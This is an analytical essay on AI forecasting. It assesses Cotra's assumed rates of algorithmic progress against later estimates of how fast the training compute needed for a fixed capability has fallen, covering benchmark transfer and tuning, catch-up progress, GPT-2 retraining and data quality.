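The adjustment is modest compared with Christiano's range of 13 to 36 months. Two years is near the middle, three years is at the slow end, and only the lifetime anchor's 3.5 years falls outside. The adjustment is considerable when measured against the ImageNet result, the only one of these series about training neural networks. Lengthening the halving time from 16 months to two years cuts a decade of progress from 180-fold to 32-fold, and lengthening it to 3.5 years cuts it to 7-fold. Starting from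 the translation results, where the requirement fell about fourfold a year, would have required a far larger adjustment to reach two years.

The differences in halving time between anchors come from Cotra's argument about the room left for improvement. The measurements do not support or contradict these differences, because neither series tests whether compute requirements should fall faster for a task that needs 10⁴¹ FLOP than for one that needs 10²⁸.

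### The criticism that the forecast leaned on one paper

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist criticised this part of the forecast soon after criticising a larger part, its dependence on continued hardware improvements. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, nostalgebraist repeats Cotra's admission of how little research she had done, and adds that she had based her numbers on a single paper about ImageNet classifiers. The blogger praised her for being open about this but complained "that she spent time on the wrong things".

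This description of Cotra's sources is slightly unfair because it leaves out the solver data and Christiano's reading of Grace. But the solver data came from the same paper, and Cotra had not studied Grace's survey herself. For neural networks in particular, she started from six models on one task.

Cotra's disclosure partly answers the objection. She also told readers that she had not searched the literature systematically and expected many of them to change her numbers. She wrote that some would reasonably choose faster progress. In 2020 there was almost no other study of algorithmic progress in deep learning for her to use. A later discussion on Astral Codex Ten says there was no other study, which is too strong given Grace's survey.

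None of this makes the estimate more reliable, but it helps readers judge how much weight to put on it. Although few studies had been published, more work on the question was possible. Hernandez and Brown had made most of their measurements by retraining freely available models, and had listed the further measurements they most wanted to see.

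## Can efficiency gains on a benchmark tell us about transformative AI?

Cotra took her starting rates from image classifiers and planning software, reduced them, and applied them to a model that nobody had built. This inference has three premises.

1. The compute needed to reach a fixed score on a benchmark has fallen at some rate.
2. The innovations behind that fall would also make a transformative model cheaper to train.
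3. They would cut its compute requirement by about the same factor.

If these assumptions all hold, the compute requirement for a transformative model has been falling at about the benchmark rate. That rate is the easiest part to measure, although it depends on which benchmark and score a researcher picks. The rest is harder to check because nobody has a transformative model to retrain with older methods. Cotra expected the requirement for a transformative model to fall more slowly than the benchmark rate, while other researchers have argued that it falls faster.

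### Why progress might be slower than on benchmarks

In a passage that Astral Codex Ten reprints, Cotra describes benchmarks as narrow problems with a simple, well-defined score that large groups of researchers can optimise directly. Someone working on ImageNet can change a classifier, retrain it and see whether its accuracy rose. Some of the changes that raise accuracy will help only with ImageNet.

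A transformative task has no benchmark score, so Cotra expected any fall in its compute requirement to come from work on proxies. Researchers would find ways to train image classifiers or language models with less compute, and some of those gains would carry over to the transformative task.

Suppose, as a rough calculation, that a factor of four in the 44-fold ImageNet saving came from changes that help only on ImageNet. The remaining factor of 11 over seven years corresponds to a halving time of about two years, which Cotra assumed for her three largest anchors. Her 3.5-year halving time for the lifetime anchor would mean that only a factor of four carries over beyond ImageNet. She did not derive her numbers this way, but they imply roughly these splits.

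Her remaining reason is that a transformative model may need progress on several partly independent problems, such as vision, language and motor control. If the total compute is the sum of what each problem requires, progress on one problem reduces the total only slightly. For example, if vision takes 10% of the compute, halving its requirement reduces the total by 5%, and eliminating it would reduce the total by only 10%.

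The effect grows over time if the parts improve at different speeds. In this example, each part starts at 100 units of compute.

| Year | Vision (halves every year) | Language (halves every 2 years) | Motor control (halves every 4 years) | Total | Halving time of the total at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 | 1.7 years |
| 4 | 6 | 25 | 50 | 81 | 2.6 years |
| 8 | 0.4 | 6 | 25 | 32 | 3.2 years |
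| 12 | 0.02 | 1.6 | 12.5 | 14 | 3.6 years |

After eight years, vision needs 256 times less compute, but the whole model needs only about nine times less. Motor control, the slowest part to improve, now accounts for most of the compute, so the total falls at nearly the same rate as motor control. Anyone who had measured only vision would have greatly overestimated the progress of the whole model.

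The weight this deserves depends on how separate the parts are. If one innovation reduces the compute needed for all three, the total falls as fast as each of them. Vision and language share at least some innovations. For example, the Transformer was designed for translation, and researchers later used it to build image classifiers.

### Do improvements carry over to other tasks?

Hernandez and Brown attributed most of the ImageNet saving to techniques they considered "relatively task-agnostic". One was batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training and had made it possible to match an earlier classifier with one-fourteenth of the compute. Others included connections that let a signal skip a layer, and networks with fewer links between their units. None of these techniques is specific to photographs, which is a reason to expect some of the saving to transfer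 to other tasks.

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, tested whether architectures that are more accurate on ImageNet are also more accurate on practical problems. They adapted 19 architectures, from AlexNet to designs published in 2022, to each of six problems, including spotting diseased cassava leaves and identifying animals in camera-trap photographs.

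Gains on ImageNet mostly did not carry over to the other datasets. Among models with more than 70% accuracy on ImageNet, an extra percentage point was associated with 0.29 points on images of proteins in cells, 0.11 on the camera traps, and 0.05 or less on the other four datasets. Models still had room to improve on at least one of these four, a set of retinal photographs for detecting eye disease, so a performance ceiling does not explain the result there. The winning entry in a public competition scored 0.936, while Fang and colleagues reached only 0.896 with ResNet-50, even after adding extra data and other improvements, and 0.890 with the deeper ResNet-152.

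Earlier studies had found that gains on ImageNet transferred consistently, but mostly to other collections of images from the web. Fang and colleagues suggest that innovations from ImageNet's first years may have transferred more widely than later ones. That would make the 44-fold figure weaker evidence of progress beyond ImageNet, since a factor of about ten came after 2014.

However, the test measures accuracy rather than compute. If a new architecture matched an old one's accuracy on cassava leaves with a tenth of the training compute, the test would show no progress, while Hernandez and Brown's measure would show a large gain. The result makes it less certain that compute savings transfer, but it does not show that they fail to.

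Progress in language models also varies by benchmark. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates, for six benchmarks, the score that only the top 2% of openly available models exceed at a given amount of pre-training compute. This score stayed about the same from one period to the next on four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, but newer models kept exceeding it on difficult mathematics problems.

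If the attainable score at each amount of compute stays the same, the compute needed for a given score is not falling. By this measure, algorithmic progress was close to zero on four tasks but continued in mathematics. However, the comparison covers little time and ends in March 2025. Three of its four periods last only three months, so it could easily miss a moderate trend.

There is also evidence that progress is fairly general. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gave each of 179 models a single capability number and used it to predict the model's scores on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, this number accounted for about 81% of the variation on average. It also predicted the length of tasks that models can complete, measured in human working time, better than most individual benchmarks did.

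The exceptions suggest some specialisation. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A more basic limitation is that models trained with more compute tend to improve at everything, so scores would rise together even if each algorithmic improvement helped with only one task.

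### Models tuned to benchmarks

Language-model benchmarks now become obsolete within a few years. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, rose from 43.9% in 2020 to 91.8% in late 2024, above the estimated level of human experts. By mid-2026, the best models scored 96–97% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, but only 43–64% on harder tests.

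A high score may also be weak evidence that a model can do the work a benchmark is supposed to represent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that a model with 90% accuracy on a programming benchmark may still be unable to build a working application. Developers can raise scores by choosing training data that resembles the test, and test questions can leak into the training data by accident (contamination). Either way, the score rises without more training compute, so researchers who compare how much compute models need to reach the same score count the rise as algorithmic progress.

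This biases the halving time only if newer models benefit more than older ones, which seems likely. Aaron Scher's *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (2025) measured progress from 2023 to 2025 with an index of ten benchmarks. Scher concedes that the index probably favours recent models, because developers in 2023 could not train models for tests that did not yet exist. A commenter on the post adds that later models are more likely to be "benchmaxxed", or tuned heavily for benchmark scores.

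Suppose the compute needed for a given score falls tenfold in a year, but heavier tuning accounts for a factor of two. Only a fivefold fall then carries over to other work, and the halving time is 5.2 months instead of 3.6. Ignoring the tuning is an error worth correcting, but progress would still be fast after the correction. The error would matter much more if it recurred every year than if it happened once in a long series.

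Nobody has a good estimate of how much tuning models to benchmarks inflates measured progress. Anson Ho, who led the Rosetta Stone study, guesses in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that tuning should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models generalise to some extent. Zhang and colleagues found no clear sign of contamination in scores on a 2025 mathematics competition, but this doesn't show how much developers tune on purpose.

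### Easy targets and hard targets

The main argument for expecting faster progress than Cotra assumed is that measurements on easy targets understate the contribution of better algorithms. An old method can reach an easy target with enough compute, so better algorithms seem to save little. The same method may need an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard target, or may never reach it, and better algorithms then account for almost all of the improvement.

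Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, make this argument against Hernandez and Brown's choice of AlexNet's accuracy. Their study is the source of Epoch AI's nine-month halving time for vision. They collected 124 ImageNet models, taking at most three from each paper and using the original developers' published results. They left out later re-implementations and models found by automated architecture search, which should exclude EfficientNet, the last point in Hernandez and Brown's trend.

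Instead of fixing one accuracy, they fitted an equation to all of the models:

P = σ(C) × σ(D).

P is the share of images for which a model's single best guess is correct. C is a score for compute and D a score for data, and the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns each score into a fraction between zero and one. The scores depend on the year and on the resources used, relative to AlexNet:

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute relative to AlexNet)

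D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images relative to AlexNet).

A year of algorithmic progress adds 0.159 to the compute score, as much as a 2.8-fold increase in compute. This implies that compute requirements halve every ln 2 × 0.154/0.159 years, or about eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu then refitted the equation to many random resamples of their data and got an average halving time of 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.4 months. They assumed a constant rate of progress and warn that their data are too poor to test that assumption.

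They also divided the gains in accuracy among algorithms, compute and data. Algorithms accounted for 25–71% of the improvement, depending on the pair of models compared, and on the whole mattered about as much as compute. Most of the algorithmic contribution came from using compute more efficiently, and little came from using data better.

Their halving time is shorter than Hernandez and Brown's 16 months, which they attribute partly to AlexNet's accuracy being an easy target. Their appendix gives halving times for five targets. The last column below is not from their paper. It comes from rearranging their equations, using ImageNet's 1.28 million training images and the coefficients for 2017.

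| Target accuracy | Halving time in the appendix | Halving time from the equations |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 months | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.46 months | 7.4 months |
| 80% | 6.71 months | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.35 months | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.67 months | No solution |

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that the halving time can differ by a factor of ten depending on the target. But the appendix does not explain the calculation or give uncertainty ranges. Nearly all of the difference also comes from the 88% row; between 60% and 84%, the halving time shortens by less than a third.

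The equations show why the last row is so extreme. Since P is a product of two fractions, it can never exceed σ(D), however much compute a developer uses. Call this ceiling S. For a fixed number of images, the halving time in months is

12 × ln 2 × 0.154 / [0.159 + 0.019 × S(1 − S)/(S − P)].

When the target P is well below the ceiling S, the last term is small and the halving time is close to eight months. As P approaches S, the term grows without limit and the halving time shrinks towards zero. With ImageNet's own training images, the ceiling is about 86% in 2012 and 87% in 2017, and reaches 88% in about 2023.

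The halving time for 88% is therefore very sensitive to small errors in the ceiling. The formula gives 0.6 months if the ceiling is 88.1%, 1.1 months if it is 88.2%, and 3.7 months if it is 89%. The best models without extra training data had reached only about 87%, so there was no real model at 88% to check the result against.

The trend in the other rows is also uncertain, because it depends entirely on the coefficient for yearly improvement in the use of data, which is 0.019 with an interval from −0.036 to 0.089. If the coefficient were zero, every target would have the same halving time of about eight months, and if it were negative, progress would be slower on harder targets.

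Astral Codex Ten attributes much of Cotra's error to this effect. It argues that AlexNet was an easy task and that later research found measured progress varies by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. In the vision data, only the 88% row supports a gap that large. Hernandez and Brown also found almost no difference when they checked progress at ResNet-50's higher accuracy.

In Scher's results for language models, the rate of progress doesn't rise steadily with difficulty either. The compute needed for an index score of 20 fell about ninefold a year, compared with 17-fold for a score of 40 and sixfold for 60. Some scores in between gave much higher rates, but those are based on only a handful of models.

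Newer models sometimes improve most on hard tasks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared which tasks successive generations could solve and found this pattern on four of six benchmarks. But hard tasks can show larger gains simply because older models already solve the easy ones. *CurveShift* (2026) examined tasks of different lengths and reproduced most of the apparent shift towards harder ones with a single rising ability score, without assuming any special acceleration on hard tasks.

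The logical point holds even though these measurements are weak. If an old method cannot reach a target with any amount of compute, reaching it takes a breakthrough in Cotra's sense, which a halving time cannot describe. We don't know whether the methods of 2020 could perform a transformative task with enough compute.

### Capabilities that no model has reached

These halving times all measure *catch-up progress*, the fall in compute needed to reach a capability that some model has already reached. If the first model to pass a test is trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, and another passes with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026, catch-up progress over that year is tenfold. As Scher explains, measuring it requires only the models' release dates, scores and training compute.

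Before 2025 there would have been nothing to measure, because nobody had tried to pass the test with the methods of 2024. Doing so might have taken 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP or 10³⁰. Any estimate of progress before the first success therefore depends on a counterfactual about how much compute earlier methods would have needed. Hernandez and Brown describe one version, in which somebody scales up the models of 2012, with more data and some tuning "but nothing more clever than that", until they match the best models of 2018.

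Researchers can estimate how much compute old methods would need to match a newer model by training a series of small models with those methods and extending the trend to larger ones. This estimate is an extrapolation rather than an observation, and it becomes less reliable the further they extend the trend. Estimating the compute for a transformative model is harder still, because no one knows what score on any test would show that a model is transformative.

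Catch-up progress could be faster than progress towards new capabilities. Once a strong model exists, developers can use its answers to train a smaller one, which is called *distillation*. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97% of the capability of its predecessor BERT with 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT depended on. Competitors also learn from the first success that the goal is achievable, and may learn how to achieve it.

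Cotra's forecast treats a tenfold efficiency gain as equivalent to a training run ten times larger, so the gain brings new capabilities within reach. Distillation does not have this effect, because the developer with the largest model has no stronger one to learn from. Part of the measured catch-up progress would therefore reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities without bringing a transformative model closer. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds a similar division, with more compute accounting for most advances among the leading language models and efficiency gains mainly reducing the compute needed for capabilities below that level.

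*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) draws a related distinction between efficiency and capability in a model of AI research. Efficiency is how much research a unit of compute produces on tasks AI can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks AI can do at all. Increasing efficiency is like hiring more workers of the same ability, which doesn't help with tasks none of them can do. Tadepalli is concerned with the compute used to run models rather than train them, but in both cases a drop in the compute needed for old tasks is weak evidence about when AI will manage new ones.

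Progress before the first success could also be faster than catch-up progress. Hernandez and Brown argue that, far enough in the past, the only way to solve many problems was to try every possibility. The total compute saved between that point and the first practical solution is astronomically large, and catch-up measurements include none of it. This suggests that the compute requirement may often fall faster before anyone can meet it than afterwards, but it does not establish how fast the requirement falls in any particular decade.

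Cotra's forecast needs the rate before the first success. Catch-up data bear on this only indirectly, and they could err in either direction.

### An explicit factor for transfer

Later forecasters made Cotra's adjustment a separate input. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model (2023) estimates the compute needed for transformative AI by extrapolating how language models improve with scale, then projects spending, hardware and algorithms much as Cotra did. It multiplies the rate of algorithmic progress from Erdil and Besiroglu's vision study by a "domain transfer multiplier". A multiplier of one means that algorithmic progress towards transformative AI is as fast as in vision, and 0.5 means that each halving of the compute requirement takes twice as long.

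Epoch AI polled its own staff to set the multiplier, which has a median of 0.66 and an 80% range from 0.36 to 1.24. A multiplier below 1 means that progress towards transformative AI is slower than progress in vision, and the distribution gives this about a four in five chance. Each run of the simulation draws one multiplier and uses it for the whole forecast, so uncertainty about how well progress in vision transfers to transformative AI widens the range of dates. Cotra's forecast did not include this uncertainty because its halving times were fixed.

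The main text puts the vision rate at 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, a halving time of nine months. With the median multiplier, this becomes about 14 months. (The technical appendix uses 0.55 instead. Its range matches an earlier staff poll that the vision study was supposed to replace, so the figure is probably out of date.)

Cotra's discount was similar in size to Epoch AI's. Lengthening the ImageNet halving time from 16 months to two years multiplies the rate of progress by 0.67, almost exactly Epoch AI's median. Her three-year and 3.5-year halving times correspond to multipliers of 0.44 and 0.38, which are within Epoch AI's 80% range. For the anchors with a two-year halving time, nearly all of the difference between the forecasts comes from the initial halving time for vision, which was 16 months for Cotra and nine for Epoch AI.

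The multiplier came from a staff poll, so this agreement shows only that two groups of forecasters made similar guesses. Like Cotra's halving times, the multiplier also leaves out breakthroughs, because it represents imperfect transfer as a steady slowdown.

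## How fast has the compute needed for a given capability fallen?

According to most estimates, the compute a language model needs to reach a fixed capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even the low end is much faster than Cotra's halving times, which imply an annual factor of 1.2 to 1.4. The uncertainty compounds, so after five years the requirement would have fallen about 240-fold at the low end of the range and almost 800-million-fold at the high end.

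### Two ways to estimate the rate

Every estimate relies on models' release dates, capabilities and training compute. Developers often keep training compute secret, so researchers infer it from public details, such as the model's size and the amount of text used to train it.

In the simpler method, a researcher picks a capability level, finds the first model to reach it, adds each later model that reached it with less compute than any before, and fits a line to their training compute over time. If the first model took 10²⁵ FLOP in January 2024, another took 3 × 10²⁴ in July, and a third took 10²⁴ the following January, the compute needed fell tenfold in a year. This method requires no assumptions about how capability depends on compute, but only a handful of models qualify at each level, so one unusual model can change the slope. In a February 2026 overview for Epoch AI, Anson Ho gives the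 example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If compute requirements kept falling fivefold each month, they would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

The other method fits a statistical model to all the data at once, with capability depending on compute and time. In a simple version,

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

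where k measures how much capability extra compute buys, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and rises over time. If b rises by g in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(g/k).

This method can use many more models, but the result depends heavily on k. With g held fixed, halving k turns a tenfold annual fall into a hundredfold one. And k is hard to estimate, because developers have improved their algorithms and enlarged their training runs at the same time. Few models combine new algorithms with little compute, or old algorithms with a lot of it, so the data provide little evidence about how much each contributed.

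### Text prediction from 2012 to 2023

Ho and Tamay Besiroglu led the best-known study, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which uses the statistical method. They gathered results for more than 400 models on three old collections of text, two of them from Wikipedia, and had enough information to use 231 of the models. They measured capability by how well a model predicts the next word, expressed as a *loss* that falls as the predictions improve. Researchers have reported this measure for much longer than any modern benchmark has existed.

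Their equation extends a standard formula for how loss depends on a model's size and its training data:

loss = A / N^p + B / D^q.

In the formula, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and A, B, p and q are constants. To represent algorithmic progress, the formula replaces N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the calendar year, so a 2020 model behaves like a larger 2015 model trained on more text. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the two growth rates add. If effective size doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, the compute requirement would halve every 8 months.

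The best estimate was that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a fall by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which later writers usually round to three. Ho and Besiroglu's team tried around 90 versions of the equation, and combining the ten that predicted best gave a halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Epoch AI's 2026 overview, which uses updated data, also puts the central estimate at threefold a year, but with an interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

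The main weakness is that the trend extends far beyond the data. It implies that algorithms improved about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, yet no comparison in the dataset shows a saving of even 10,000-fold, because nobody in 2014 was training language models on the enormous amounts of compute that such a comparison would need. The total therefore comes from the equation rather than from any observed pair of models. The study also covers only *pre-training*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not the later *post-training* that teaches it to follow instructions or reason through problems.

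### Benchmark scores since 2023

Ho and colleagues applied the simpler equation above to the single capability number calculated from 38 benchmarks. To find k, they compared models within three generations of Meta's Llama, each with four sizes of model. Models within a generation share the same algorithms and data, so differences in capability should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute requirement fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

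The estimated annual fall in required compute varies by generation, from fourfold for Llama 2 and fivefold for the original Llama models to twentyfold for Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. Including the uncertainty within each generation, the estimates range from no progress to a fiftyfold fall each year.

They also tried several other approaches:

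- Tracking the models with the best algorithms, instead of the most capable models, gave a ninefold fall.
- Estimating k from all models together gave 2.7-fold or 3.5-fold, depending on which frontier they tracked. This is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, and the fit credits compute with some of the gains from algorithms.
- A single regression on compute and release date gave twentyfold, although the two rise together so closely that it struggles to separate them.
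- Fitting lines through the cheapest models gave a median of tenfold, with results from twofold to 400-fold at different capability levels.

Scher's main analysis used the line-fitting method, combining Epoch AI's compute estimates with the ten-benchmark index for models from 2023 to 2025. Across capability levels, the median fall in required compute was 16-fold a year. An average weighted towards the levels with better data was about 60-fold, but one level at which the requirement apparently fell 30,000-fold a year pulled it up, so the median is the safer summary. Taking other studies into account, Scher forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

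Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba make rates like these easier to believe. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute, which works out to about a fortyfold reduction per year.

A commenter objected that the result came mostly from Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had made up for mediocre algorithms with huge amounts of compute. Scher removed both models and got the same median, and the commenter withdrew the claim. The commenter still thought the method unreliable because reasonable changes to it moved the results so much. This objection is harder to answer, because the line always follows the model with the lowest compute and so picks out any model whose compute has been underestimated. A few such mistakes led an early version of the analysis to estimate that compute requirements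 fell about 200-fold a year.

Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker reached a much lower figure in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), a study of how slower compute growth would affect the length of tasks AI can complete. Epoch AI lists their estimate, which comes from a statistical model, as threefold a year, with a 95% interval from 2 to 40. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill co-wrote, reports the same estimate as 3.5-fold, a small difference relative to the interval.

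Ho's best guess in the 2026 overview is that the compute needed falls tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The estimate tries to count all training compute, including post-training. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and adds that the guess might change from day to day. The argument for fast progress is that it keeps appearing in estimates made with different methods, and it also appears in individual cases. The open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 had five years earlier but scored far higher on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Ho puts that improvement at two to five times a year, based on how scores rose with compute among OpenAI's earlier models. This supports several-fold annual progress, but is below the tenfold guess.

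### Are all developers equally efficient?

Whitfill has raised a more basic objection to the statistical method. The 2024 study treats algorithmic quality as a function of the date alone, so it assumes that everyone training a model at a given time has equally good algorithms and data. In practice, algorithms and data vary between developers, and the differences can bias the result in either direction.

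Suppose that using ten times more compute raises a model's score on some scale of capability by 10 points, and that better algorithms add 10 points a year at fixed compute. The compute needed for a given score then falls tenfold a year. Suppose also that the developer with the most compute has the best algorithms, with ten times as much compute as a rival whose algorithms are a year behind. Its model will score 20 points higher. An analyst who assumes that the two developers have equal algorithms will attribute all 20 points to compute, and will therefore estimate that a year's progress of 10 points reduces the compute requirement by only half an order of magnitude, or about 3.2-fold.

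If the developer with more compute has worse algorithms, the error goes the other way. Suppose those algorithms lower its score by 5 points, which cuts its lead to 5. A tenfold increase in compute then seems to add only 5 points, so a year's progress looks equivalent to a hundredfold increase in compute.

Ho reports that Whitfill's argument implies the true growth rate could be as low as one-ninth of the 2024 study's estimate, and calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". At that rate, a halving time of eight months would become six years, longer than any Cotra assumed. But this is an extreme case, and Whitfill's argument also allows for faster progress than the study estimated.

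The Llama comparisons avoid part of the problem because each one holds the developer and training recipe fixed. But they use only twelve models, and the next step, measuring how b rises, still involves comparing different developers.

Fitting a line to the data also counts gaps between companies as progress over time. Grok 3 was the first model in Scher's data to reach a score of 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with much less estimated compute. Anthropic's methods were already more efficient than xAI's before that week.

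### Training GPT-2 again

Retraining an old model with new methods avoids many of these problems, because researchers can measure the compute directly. The usual target is GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Cunningham and colleagues write that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year.

They give no source, but the number very probably comes from Whitfill. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, cites a Whitfill analysis that found a 707-fold speedup on fixed hardware. That speedup includes gains in *throughput*, the number of operations a chip performs per second. Using less precise arithmetic, for instance, raises throughput without reducing the number of operations that training requires.

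The number of FLOP fell much less. METR reports that Whitfill and another researcher, Hans Gundlach, both estimate that it fell by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year, which compounds to between 27-fold and 41-fold over seven years. The rest of the 707-fold speedup, a factor of roughly twenty, must therefore come from higher throughput. In Cotra's model, higher throughput counts as hardware progress because a dollar buys more FLOP. Using the 707-fold figure for the compute requirement would overstate how far that requirement fell, and would count part of the gain twice if the hardware trend already included it.

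The data behind these estimates come from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Much of this came from catching up with existing research. METR sorted the 77 records by where their ideas came from, and found that existing techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries gave a 6.7-fold speedup, adapted ones another threefold, and ideas invented for the contest only 1.6-fold. Spreading the gain over the years since 2019 therefore gives a fairer rate than spreading it over the contest alone, which gives more than sixfold a year.

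*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) gives throughput a much smaller role than Whitfill's analysis does. Nearly all of the contest's speedup came from using fewer FLOP, and throughput gains before the contest added a factor of only about 2.25. Together with the FLOP savings, this makes training about 75 times cheaper, rather than 707 times. Gundlach warns that the throughput figure could be well off because the records of GPT-2's original training are poor.

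Willison (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, who wrote the code that the speedrun started from, as saying that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2 fell 600-fold in seven years, from about $43,000 to $73. This is also a fall of about 2.5 times a year, but it is measured in dollars and so includes cheaper chips. It also compares models by their scores on 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning, not by loss. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, roughly divides the fall into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from running the hardware better, 5 from better learning algorithms and 8 from better data. Only the last two reduce the FLOP required, by a combined factor of 40, or 1.7 a year.

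Progress measured by retraining GPT-2 is slower than in the other studies, partly because the task is so narrow. The speedrun fixes the training data and allows only a small model, so it misses improvements in data and any technique that helps mainly in larger runs. On the other hand, contestants tune their code for this one task, and some of their tricks are unlikely to work elsewhere. The developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 did, however, adopt Muon, a training method invented for the contest.

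### The estimates side by side

The table converts each result into a yearly factor and a halving time. Ranges without a percentage show the spread of results across models or capability levels.

| Estimate | Fall per year | Halving time | Range for the yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, original result | 2.7x | 8.4 months | 1.8x to 6.4x (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, main estimate | 6x | 4.6 months | 1x to 50x |
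| Ho and colleagues, models with the best algorithms | 9x | 3.8 months | 3x to 40x |
| Ho and colleagues, k from all models | 2.7x or 3.5x | 8.4 or 6.6 months | 1.1x to 6.5x, or 2.6x to 4.8x (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, single regression | 20x | 2.8 months | 7x to 40x (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, fitted lines | 10x | 3.6 months | 2x to 400x |
| Scher, median of fitted lines | 16x | 3 months | None given |
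| Scher, weighted average of fitted lines | 60x | 2 months | None given |
| Scher, overall judgment | 20x | 2.8 months | 2x to 200x (80%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3x to 3.5x | 6.6 to 7.6 months | 2x to 40x (95%) |
| Ho, best guess in 2026 | 10x | 3.6 months | 2x to 50x (80%) |
| GPT-2's loss, training time on fixed hardware | 2.5x | 9 months | None given |
| GPT-2's loss, FLOP only | 1.6x to 1.7x | 16 to 18 months | None given |
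| Cotra's 2020 assumptions | 1.2x to 1.4x | 24 to 42 months | |

In all of the central estimates, compute requirements fall faster than Cotra assumed, though the FLOP-only result for GPT-2 is close to the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown found for image classifiers. A severalfold fall each year is a reasonable summary of the broader studies. Choosing between threefold and tenfold is mostly guesswork, but the two rates differ by a factor of about 400 after five years.

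Newer data have not settled how fast compute requirements have fallen. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still used the threefold figure from 2024 in their calculations. They describe the compute estimates for models since 2024 as uncertain and ask AI companies to publish the actual amounts.

### Better data

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold each year, as in the faster estimates, the later model's methods would be about a million times more efficient. Ho finds this hard to reconcile with the models' designs, which are not very different.

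In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge attributes most of this progress to better training data. Early language models learned from largely uncurated web pages. Developers now filter that text heavily, pay experts to write new material, and use AI models to generate more, often for the tasks they want a model to do well. They also spend heavily on this data. Surge AI, one supplier, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025. A model that learns from better examples needs fewer of them, so its training takes less compute even if the algorithm is the same.

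The 2024 study cannot test this directly. In its fitted equation, most of the algorithmic gains come from using data more efficiently and little from using parameters more efficiently, as we would expect if Millidge is right. But "effective data" grows whether the text improves or the algorithm learns more from each word. Ho also considers the split between data and parameters weak evidence, because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed it.

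Gundlach used Karpathy's reproductions of GPT-2 for a more direct check. According to Karpathy, the largest GPT-2 processed about 100 billion *tokens*, or fragments of text, during training. Karpathy matched its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, with fewer than 30 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a modern collection of educational web pages. That is less than a third as many. Matching the smallest GPT-2 took fewer than 10 billion tokens, about a tenth as many as the original used.

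Better text accounts for only part of this. OpenAI trained GPT-2 by going over the same dataset many times, and probably chose a poor balance between model size and the amount of data. Gundlach estimates that data quality alone cut the compute needed by a factor of two to four, and concludes that how developers use data matters more than the data itself. When all the data-related gains are added to the speedrun's savings, the compute needed falls about 2.2-fold a year instead of 1.6-fold.

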